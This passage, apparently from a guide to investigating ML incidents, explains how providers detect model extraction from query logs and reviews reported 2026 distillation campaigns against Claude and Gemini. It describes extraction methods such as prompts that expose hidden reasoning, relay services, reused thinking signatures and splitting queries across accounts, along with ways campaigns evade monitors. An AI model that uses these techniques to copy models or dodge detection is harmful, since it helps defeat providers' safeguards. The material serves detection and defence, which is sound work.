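Recording an unexplained failure can also help investigators understand later ones. According to the former ByteDance colleagues, LlamaGen's developers had trouble training their model in March 2024 until they downloaded a fresh copy of the supporting language model's weights. The problem disappeared, and nobody established the cause. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would have shown that the weights were different. If the team had kept the faulty file and noted who supplied it, they could have compared it with the failures that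 began in May.

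## Checking query logs for model extraction

Copying a model normally doesn't change the model or its training data, so a replay comparison will look normal and there is no suspect batch of records to remove. The investigator therefore has to work from the query logs.

If the inquiry began with a drift alert, the investigator can start by recalculating the drift measure without each large client in turn. Suppose the population stability index for purchase amounts is 0.14 with every client included and 0.02 without one shop. Shoppers in general haven't changed, so the investigator needs to explain that shop's requests. The explanation may well be harmless, and most of the work in an extraction inquiry is distinguishing a client who is copying the model from one whose requests are just unusual.

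### What copying requires and what it leaves in the logs

Someone copying a model has to send enough queries to cover the cases the copy will face. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied two image classifiers with different numbers of queries. Their copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached an agreement score of 82.9% with the original on new images after 100 queries, all real images, and 97.9% after 102,400 queries, nearly all artificial images. The traffic-sign classifier was harder to copy, and about 110,000 queries gave a score of at most 62.5%.

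No fixed number of queries therefore distinguishes a customer from someone copying the model. The copies also agreed with the originals almost as well when the researchers used only the predicted label as when they used the full list of probabilities. A client that never asks for probabilities could still be copying the model.

| Signal | Why copying produces it | Innocent customer who looks the same | How to tell them apart |
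|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Each answer is a training example | A new integration, or a shop rescoring a year of old orders | See whether the requests match the shop's real orders, and whether volume falls after the launch |
| Wide coverage | The copy has to handle every kind of case | A marketplace, or a firm that checks payments for many shops | Compare the range of requests with the client's business |
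| Repeated templates | A program writes the queries | A company's script puts the same instruction before every document | Read the part that changes: real work differs from a list of exercises |
| Requests for reasoning | Worked answers can teach a copy more than bare ones | Students, teachers and developers who want to check an answer | Look for follow-up questions about the answer |
| Several accounts moving together | The copier divides a large job among accounts | A class with a homework deadline, or a team evaluating the model | See whether the accounts drift apart after the deadline, or ask the team what it is testing |

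Requests for reasoning are the least tested of these signals, and none of the detection studies described below measured them. Coordinated activity across accounts can also have an ordinary technical cause, because some developer tools spread one customer's requests over several access keys. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a language model gateway that has a mode for this, and proposals to add such a mode to two coding tools.

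A customer's evaluation run is the hardest legitimate activity to tell apart from model extraction. A company choosing between models may use a script and several accounts to send each model a whole set of test questions, and never ask a follow-up question. Someone trying to copy the model could send exactly the same questions. The difference is how the answers are used, which the provider can't see, so the investigator usually has to ask the customer and check the reply against the contract.

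The payments company can match the transactions it scored against its payment ledger. Purchases invented to extract the model never lead to a payment. Neither do the purchases a shop's developers make up to test new software, but those should stop soon after it launches. If 95% of a client's requests still have no matching payment two months after the launch, software testing is a poor explanation.

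### Checking one account at a time

Early detectors looked for a copier within a single account's queries. Juuti and colleagues presented theirs, also called PRADA, as the first general method for detecting the extraction of neural networks. It works in four steps:

1. For each new query, find the client's earlier queries that received the same answer, and record the distance to the nearest one.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard those more than three standard deviations from the average.
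3. Calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
4. Raise an alarm if W falls below a chosen threshold.

The method assumes that an ordinary customer's queries arrive in a natural and consistent way, so the distances between them roughly follow a bell curve. The copying programs of the time often made new queries by changing earlier ones in fixed-size steps, so the same few distances recurred and produced spikes instead of a curve.

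On the digit classifier, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 detected all three attacks tested, two within 130 queries and the third after 5,560, and raised no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 also gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught all four but produced many false alarms on one harmless kind of client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues concluded that the threshold depends on the application and that the method may not be reliable everywhere.

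Later work found that the assumption about distances often fails. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that queries a model with ordinary pictures from outside its task, such as pictures of clothing for a model that reads digits. PRADA did worse still on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that, on questions for language models, the original method raised an alarm on 51.6% of harmless query streams and 49.0% of copying ones, so an alarm was no evidence of copying.

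Any detector that checks accounts separately can also miss a copier who splits the queries among many accounts, because each account may then look like an ordinary customer.

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Liu and colleagues proposed comparing a whole window of traffic, from one account or many, with past traffic that the operator believes to be harmless. The operator doesn't need any examples of attacks. Their test turns each query into an embedding and compares the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the drift measure based on average similarity. To reduce the effect of chance, it compares a window of 1,500 queries with 20 random samples of past traffic and averages the results. The test raises an alarm if the window's score is higher than 95% of the scores from 1,000 comparisons of harmless traffic with other harmless traffic.

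The researchers tried this on fourteen pairings of harmless and copying queries. The test raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless windows and caught every window in which copying queries made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the traffic. It caught 93.7% of windows at a 10% share and 59.0% at a 5% share, which is 75 queries out of 1,500. A competing method caught 70.5% at the 5% share but raised false alarms on 14.2% of harmless windows.

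Larger windows make copying traffic much easier to detect when it is a small share of the total. On five of the pairings, with copying traffic at a 5% share, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. A small provider may have to wait days to collect a window that large.

The test also depends on clean reference data. When the researchers replaced 5% of the supposedly harmless past traffic with copying queries, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. The test also detected only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of the queries were copying, down from 59.7%, because those windows now looked just like the reference.

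Most of the harmless queries in this study came from research datasets such as film reviews and news articles, which don't change from week to week as customers' queries do. Christmas shopping could set off this alarm at the payments company, as it could other drift alarms. The alarm also doesn't identify an account, so the investigator still has to repeat the comparison, leaving out one client or group of clients at a time.

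### A monitor for cooperating accounts

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a provider can find a group of cooperating accounts from their queries alone, when payment, network and device records don't connect them. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Khilar designed a monitor using about one million user messages sent between April 2023 and April 2024, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks of held-out data.

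In each simulated campaign, 50 cooperating accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones. The cooperating accounts sent about 1,640 prompts a week in total, or 33 each, which was typical for an account in the data. Most of the main tests used maths problems from MetaMathQA, a dataset for training language models.

The most robust version of the monitor works as follows:

1. Turn each query into an embedding, and combine each account's queries into one list of numbers that describes its topics.
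2. Subtract what was normal in the previous four weeks, and then the average change across all accounts in the current week. The remainder, y, describes how the account differs from the others.
3. For every pair of accounts a and b, calculate how closely their differences point in the same direction: (y_a · y_b) ÷ (|y_a| |y_b|). The result is 1 for the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.
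4. Pick the group of accounts whose directions agree most.
5. Give the group a high score if its queries concentrate on one topic without being near-duplicates of each other, and raise an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Step 3 ignores how much an account differs from ordinary users. An account that sends half maths problems and half everyday questions differs in the same direction as one that sends only maths, but by less. An earlier version gave more weight to accounts with large differences, and a third version scored up to 20 groups and kept the highest score. The table gives the results for the 17 later weeks.

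| | Large differences count more | Direction only | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaigns of maths problems caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaigns with half ordinary questions caught | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Harmless evaluation from 10 accounts flagged | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless evaluation from 3 accounts flagged | 88% | 34% | 93% |

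The monitor caught 86% to 100% of the undisguised campaigns each week, and Khilar got the same range with a second embedding model. In the design data, detectors that checked accounts one at a time caught at most 1%. The traffic-window test from Liu and colleagues caught 60% of the maths campaigns there, but real users vary more than research datasets do, and its false alarm rate was 11.6% against a target of 1%.

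The false-alarm rate is about 2%, twice what the threshold was meant to allow. This estimate is uncertain because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks, even though Khilar tested many samples of accounts from each week. Another 17 weeks could easily give a different rate.

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher. The data are consumer chats, not business traffic through an API, and Khilar had to treat each IP address as an account, although some people share an address and others use several. In the study's favour, Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed. The payments company can't apply the detection rates to its fraud model, because card transactions are a different kind of data.

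### What the monitor missed or misread

The monitor detects groups of accounts moving towards an unusual topic together, whatever the reason. Khilar first expected it to recognise machine-written training questions, but in the design data, the earlier version caught campaigns of questions written by people more often (94%) than campaigns of generated ones (79%).

That is why it flags customers' evaluation runs about as often as copying, and why a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group in the same week. That group might be hundreds of students sending the same problems before a deadline, or a company's scripts sending similar prompts from several accounts. By Khilar's measure, ordinary users were about twice as coordinated in the 17 later weeks as in the design data, so a provider has to keep measuring coordination among its own users.

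Campaigns that grew slowly were a more serious problem. When a campaign built up over the eight weeks before the test, the direction-only monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions' rates fell to 2% and 0%. This happened because the campaign's own traffic had become part of the history that set the alarm threshold. As with gradual poisoning, a fixed older baseline helps somewhat. In the design data, a baseline fixed from early weeks raised detection of a slow campaign from 12% to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms.

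The simulated campaigns were also unusually concentrated. The 50 cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. At shares of 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low. In simulations with up to 10,000 accounts, the cooperating group would still have scored above the threshold, but the earlier version of the monitor increasingly picked the wrong accounts to score.

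Account linkage can help by connecting seemingly separate accounts through payment, network, device or content evidence. When Khilar assumed that a provider had already identified 30% of a group, looking for accounts that differed in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. This test used a threshold chosen with hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the group's size, so a real investigation would probably do worse. The result still suggests starting from a few linked accounts and working outwards. An alarm alone gives an incomplete list. In the design data, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the earlier version flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of its members.

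Some copiers may not need to write their own questions. A relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to someone else's model and can keep the answers. Khilar shows, without simulating relays, why they could defeat any monitor that relies on queries alone. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor is allowed to raise false alarms in a share α of weeks. The monitor can then detect the campaign at most α ÷ π of the time. If α is 1% and π is 10%, the limit is 10%. A more sensitive monitor would raise too many alarms on the harmless group.

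Khilar also measured what the copier gained by training a small language model on each campaign's questions and answers. The model had 360 million parameters and could solve 3.5% of a set of school maths problems before this training. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 queries raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points, or 42% of that gain, because many of their queries were of little use for training.

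This is encouraging for providers but rests on thin evidence. Khilar used one small model, one set of 400 problems and two training runs, and took the answers from existing datasets and chat logs instead of a live model. Hidden campaigns helped the model solve only 4 to 18 more problems. A different model that already had some skill in maths gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900, so a copier with a model like that could stop long before any monitor raised an alarm. Even a fast alarm comes after some of the damage, since an undisguised campaign collected enough answers in the first week to raise the small model's score by 8.8 points.

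### Slowing accounts at random

A provider that suspects a group of accounts of model extraction can also run an experiment. Each week for 12 weeks, it decides at random whether to slow the group's access, and it monitors a second group of accounts that send similar queries. If the second group's traffic on the suspect topic rises when the provider slows the first, someone may be moving queries from the first group to the second.

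Because the provider chooses the slowed weeks by coin toss, ordinary drift, such as a rise in everyone's traffic at Christmas, can match the schedule only by chance. There are 4,094 possible schedules, leaving out those in which the provider slows the group every week or never. The provider calculates the difference between slowed and normal weeks under the real schedule, then repeats the calculation with the same traffic for the other schedules. If fewer than 1% of them give a difference as large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

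In Khilar's simulations, the test gave one false result in 120 runs without a campaign. When the suspect group contained about half of the cooperating accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved work to the rest. Campaigns that didn't move the work lost 40% of their output.

A legitimate team with backup accounts behaves the same way, because its software sends work through another account when one is slow. Such a team set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Khilar estimates that, at the precision the monitor achieved in large groups, each detection would also slow about 16 to 42 innocent accounts. For the payments company, that could mean delaying fraud checks for honest shops for up to three months, so it should first ask the clients for an explanation.

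### How often an alarm would be right

Even if a detector catches 86% of campaigns and raises false alarms in only 1.8% of other weeks, whether most of its alarms are right depends on how often campaigns occur.

Suppose a provider has a campaign in one week out of 50. Over 5,000 weeks (or 100 weeks at each of 50 similar providers), there would be 100 weeks with a campaign and 4,900 without:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
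|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| No campaign | 88 | 4,812 | 4,900 |
| Total | 174 | 4,826 | 5,000 |

Of the 174 alarms, 86 would be right, or about 49%. If campaigns occurred in only one week out of 500, about 9% of alarms would be right. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, since it lowers the probability of a campaign from 2% to 0.3%. This applies only to the kinds of campaign the monitor can catch, which exclude relays and slow growth.

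Evaluation runs make the alarms less reliable. If customers run a large evaluation in a tenth of the weeks without an extraction campaign, and each evaluation has an 87% chance of setting off the alarm, there would be about 505 false alarms instead of 88, and only about 15% of alarms would indicate a real campaign. A provider can rule out many of the extra false alarms by asking customers to announce evaluations in advance and checking that the announced accounts, dates and questions match the log.

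Further evidence is useful only if it distinguishes a copier from the harmless customers who also set off alarms. Ten accounts that share a payment card and openly belong to one company are as consistent with a customer evaluating the model as with extraction. The shared card is harder to explain if the accounts are registered to companies that claim to be unrelated. If 30% of extraction campaigns had such a mismatch and only 1% of false alarms did, finding one would raise the probability of a campaign from 49% to about 97%.

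## How reported extraction campaigns were recognised

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and three US government agencies described extraction campaigns against commercial language models. Their reports cover real traffic, whereas most studies of detectors have to simulate it. But much of the evidence comes from companies that own the models and compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can check only a small part of it.

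An accusation of extraction usually combines three claims:

- someone coordinated the accounts;
- the provider had not authorised this use of its model;
- a named company directed the campaign.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose the payments company finds 40 client accounts that all pay with the same card. The shared card suggests that someone coordinates the accounts, while the contract determines whether the clients may train another model on the scores. Neither shows which competitor, if any, is behind the accounts.

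### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests were for | Link between accounts | Basis for naming the company |
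|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Writing out reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing | Request metadata led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, tool use | Hundreds of accounts of varied types, which hid the coordination | Request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
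| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Common infrastructure | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

Request metadata means the technical details that accompany a request, such as its network address. Anthropic doesn't specify which details it matched.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at about 1% of the total, but the report contains the most evidence about how its accounts were linked. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Students also ask for such reasoning, known as a chain of thought, so Anthropic relied on the pattern across many accounts. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic received similar prompts tens of thousands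 of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is weak evidence of extraction by itself, because honest customers also switch quickly, and a company that sends all its requests through one program can switch by changing a single setting. The match with MiniMax's product plans is also weak evidence by itself, since AI companies release models often.

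The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access through their own accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Linking an account to such a network therefore does not show that the account's requests were meant to copy a model.

Anthropic published no account records or network addresses, so outsiders can't repeat its analysis, but it said that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described "third-party routers" that Chinese companies used to get around access restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with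 DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its report to argue for limits on chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they don't make the evidence wrong.

### Google's report of 100,000 prompts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts told it to write its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's input, in an attempt to obtain the full reasoning. The questions covered many kinds of tasks, so Google concluded that someone probably wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

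Google's published evidence comes entirely from the content of the prompts. Google doesn't say how many accounts sent them, what connected the accounts, or who was responsible. It says only that extraction attempts in general came from researchers and private companies around the world.

A developer in Japan might want to read the model's reasoning in Japanese, so an instruction asking for this is weak evidence of extraction on its own. The number and range of prompts make the evidence stronger, although a large test of Gemini's language skills could look similar. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning, which didn't require identifying who was responsible.

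### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gives 2026 figures for five of them, but the figures cover periods too different to support a ranking.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak | A fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning |
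| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay | Forwarding customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Forwarding requests from users of certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign | Sending captured reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned up for training |
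| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Replaying its own users' stored conversations |

Alibaba's campaign was recognisable because its software added the same prompt to each request, instructing Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before the final answer. A provider that knows the wording can search for it across all accounts. The volume was also unusual, with the accounts making nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day, or up to about 860 each.

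The accounts were disguised more carefully than the prompts. The first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies that make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. The move suggests that someone controlled both pools, but that could have been a proxy service acting for several customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

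Moonshot's relay was very different. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, or about 39 a week, close to the 33 that was typical in Khilar's data.

The relayed requests were also ordinary in content, because they were written by real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. A monitor that looks for repeated templates or a narrow range of topics would have found little in such requests, as Khilar expected of relays.

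Anthropic doesn't explain how it recognised the relay, but it generally uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, then attributes the activity to an organisation. Moonshot's next step may have been easier to detect. Claude returns a "thinking signature" instead of its full reasoning, and software can send this reference back so that Claude can continue its earlier work. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Providers can search for new sessions that contain both a signature and a request to write out the reasoning, which together are a specific sign of extraction.

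Repetition isn't a reliable sign either. A company that Anthropic doesn't name sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, so a search for identical prompts would have missed them. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

A buyer of stored conversations may leave no trace in the provider's logs. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations saved by services that sit between Claude and its users. The requests came from real users, and the sale took place outside the provider's systems. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this trade as hard to stop because the conversations come from legitimate accounts.

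Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax is less direct. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the purpose was to collect training data. But a reseller might leave out Chinese models because its customers can already get them.

### What the US advisory adds

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory accuses six companies. Anthropic had already named five of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.AI), and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting no later than late 2024.

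They describe four main access routes:

- the AI companies' own APIs, and cloud providers that offer the same models;
- aggregators, which give access to many models through one service and strip out details that identify the user;
- "transfer stations", unofficial proxies that hide the customer's country;
- premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers.

If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. One provider's investigation may therefore reveal only part of a campaign.

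Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) list the advisory's indicators. Nearly all concern accounts and usage, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A support chatbot, or a program that works overnight |
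| A subscription with the usage of a whole company | A developer running several coding agents |
| A new subscription that reaches its limit at once | A customer moving an existing product from another provider |
| Several accounts with similar registration and payment details | One company's staff or departments |
| A sudden change in identifying metadata | A new office network or a privacy service |
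| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | A specialised business, such as a legal research service |

The indicators depend on the kind of account. Round-the-clock use is odd for a subscription meant for one person, but it would be normal at the payments company, whose clients are online shops that sell all night.

The agencies recommend better detection, sharing information between companies, and changing the answers that suspected accounts receive. For example, a provider could shorten the reasoning or move an account to a weaker model without telling the customer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. This is a serious objection because many alarms are false when campaigns are rare.

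The advisory isn't fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's reports. According to SecureWorld, it mentions MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and refers to industry disclosures about large proxy networks. Anthropic had published both details in February. An investigator should count a fact once even if a company and a government agency both report it.

Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek extracted data from GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the original R1 could not have used GPT-5's answers, though a later version of V3 could have. The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report describes an attempt by Zhipu to extract data from Fable, but none by Moonshot.

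The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, from 26 October, notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

### Query content and account linkage

The reported signals fall into two main groups, which answer different questions.

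| Source of the signal | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Query content | Alibaba's fixed prompt, Google's language instruction, requests for hidden reasoning, Moonshot's reused signatures | That someone is probably collecting training material |
| Account linkage | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, common networks, traffic that moves to new accounts after a ban | That seemingly separate accounts work together |
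| Information from outside the logs | Staff profiles, product plans, reports from other providers | Who may be responsible |

Google's campaign shows that a provider can recognise and stop an extraction attempt from the content of the requests alone. Content was much less useful against Moonshot's relay, whose requests were real questions. To find a relay, a provider has to link the accounts to a proxy network and then establish who is sending requests through it. Linking the accounts is not enough on its own, because a proxy network also carries ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic had both kinds of evidence in DeepSeek's February campaign, where the prompts suggested a purpose and the payments and timing connected the accounts.

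Request metadata can link accounts to each other, and in DeepSeek's case it also led to particular researchers. The content of requests may also help identify a company. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and such requests could reveal the sender's project.

### From coordinated accounts to a named company

Coordination is the best supported of the three claims. Providers can see payments, timing and networks directly, and Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence that support it. But the operator of a proxy service can coordinate thousands of accounts for unrelated customers.

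Whether the use was unauthorised depends on the provider's rules. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so any of the named companies would have broken its rules by using Claude for any purpose. Stolen payment cards or access keys also show unauthorised use, whoever was behind it. Neither proves copying. For example, a programmer in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a reseller breaks the same regional rule.

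The hardest thing to prove is that a company directed the campaign. Metadata that leads to a researcher suggests that the researcher took part, but does not show who approved the work. Anthropic's case is stronger where it describes sustained campaigns, purpose-built software and use of the results in a company's own models. Millions of exchanges over three months are difficult to explain as one employee's private project. Outsiders, however, have to trust Anthropic's account of the evidence. Its September report lists web domains and a network address that other organisations can look for in their own logs, but these relate to a fraudulent dating-app operation. The report lists nothing comparable for the extraction campaigns.

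Tests of the finished models provide some outside evidence. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. This suggests that the training data included outputs from other companies' models, but a developer may have collected them by accident, since chatbot answers are common on the public web.

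The agencies also say in the advisory that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they offer this as an inference and present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, but not directed, by Beijing. An incident report should distinguish between accusations of awareness, encouragement and direction.

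### The dispute over the word "attack"

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after its release. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The newspaper added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

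According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the ministry also said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Tom's Hardware mentions a possible example, a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Kimi's weights are openly available, so using it doesn't require false accounts.

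None of the three companies accused in Anthropic's February report had responded to it publicly when TechInformed covered it, and none of the six accused in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Their silence isn't evidence for or against the accusations.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic and the US agencies accept this, and Google sells tools for it. They object to the lack of permission, and in many cases to the use of false identities and stolen cards. Critics reply that American AI companies are in a poor position to complain because, as Computer Weekly notes, they are accused of training their own models on other people's data without permission. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether someone broke the terms for using Claude or Gemini.

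Whether such a breach is an attack depends on the definition. Computer security traditionally protects the confidentiality, availability and integrity of systems. Google calls extraction an attack, but says it doesn't typically threaten any of the three for users of AI services and is mainly a risk to the companies that own the models. On the traditional view, a customer who pays under its real name and trains a model on the answers has broken a contract but hasn't attacked the system. Under NIST's wider definition, this would still be an attack.

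Moonshot's relay exposed confidential information, mostly that of Moonshot's own customers. Their requests contained internal code and working passwords, which went to Anthropic, apparently without the customers' knowledge. Stolen access keys also harm the customers they belong to.

The wording matters because an accusation can have legal consequences. Just Security, a US law and policy publication, has called for sanctions and trade restrictions against the companies responsible. An investigator can avoid the dispute by describing the conduct and leaving out the label. For the payments company, an entry might read:

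*Accounts: 40, all paying with one card. Use: 95% of requests have no matching payment; the contract forbids training other models on the scores. Purpose: probably extraction; the client has not answered our questions. Directed by: unknown.*

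## Deciding when to involve the security team

A company usually has to decide whether to call its security team while an innocent explanation is still more likely. An investigator may never prove who altered a batch of records, or what a client did with a million of the model's answers. If the company waits for proof, an attacker can continue the attack. Much of the proof may also be in login and network records that only the security team can search.

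### Comparing the costs

A company can make this decision by comparing costs, even if the evidence of an attack is still weak. Let p be the probability that the cause is an attack, L the loss the company would avoid by calling if it is, and C the cost of the call. Calling is worthwhile when

p × L > C

or, put another way, when p is higher than C ÷ L.

Suppose a call to the security team costs the payments company €5,000, mainly because two analysts spend three days on the case, and would prevent €200,000 in fraud if someone had poisoned the model. The threshold for calling is then a poisoning probability of 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5%. If the probability were exactly 2.5% for every call, the company would make 40 calls on average for each real attack, spending €200,000 to save €200,000. Even a good rule therefore produces many calls that turn up nothing, and a security team that finds an attack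 in only one call out of ten shouldn't conclude that the model team calls too often.

L is usually smaller than the total damage, because a call can prevent only part of it. If the poisoned model would let through €500,000 of fraud and the security team could stop 40% of that, L is €200,000. If the model team would find the cause by itself within a week, only that week's losses count toward L. C can also rise, because three days of analysts' time is worth more when the same analysts are dealing with ransomware elsewhere in the company.

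Both figures are estimates, but the decision rarely depends on their exact values. If the call cost twice as much and avoided half as much, the threshold would be 10%, still far below proof.

### A worked case

Suppose the company's retrained model starts approving more fraudulent gift-card purchases, and about 2% of similar alerts in the past turned out to be attacks. At that rate, calling the security team would prevent €4,000 in losses on average, which is less than the call costs. The engineers keep investigating and make three findings over the next two weeks. All the figures in the table are invented.

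| Finding | How often it occurs in attacks | How often it occurs otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack | Average loss avoided by calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 2% | €4,000 |
| The errors began when the retrained model went live | 60% | 20% | 3 | 6% | €11,500 |
| The errors trace to records from one supplier | 40% | 5% | 8 | 33% | €66,000 |
| An account that nobody can explain has write access to the training data | 30% | 3% | 10 | 83% | €166,000 |

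A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a finding occurs in attacks than in other cases. To apply it, the investigator writes the probability of an attack as odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. For example, a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98. A finding with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 6 to 98, and 6 ÷ (6 + 98) is about 6%. A second finding with a ratio of 8 raises them to 48 to 98, or 33%, and a third with a ratio of 10 raises them to 480 to 98, or 83%.

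Evidence for an innocent explanation has a ratio below 1. Suppose that undoing a software release had restored the model's accuracy, and that this happens in 5% of attacks and 50% of other cases. The ratio would be 0.1, and the probability of an attack would fall from 6% to 0.6%, so the engineers would have no reason to call the security team.

Without such evidence, the engineers should call the security team as soon as they learn that the errors began at retraining. Calling then would avoid €11,500 in losses on average, more than twice the cost of the call. If they waited until they found the unexplained account, they would be 83% sure of an attack but still have no proof, and any attacker would have had another two weeks.

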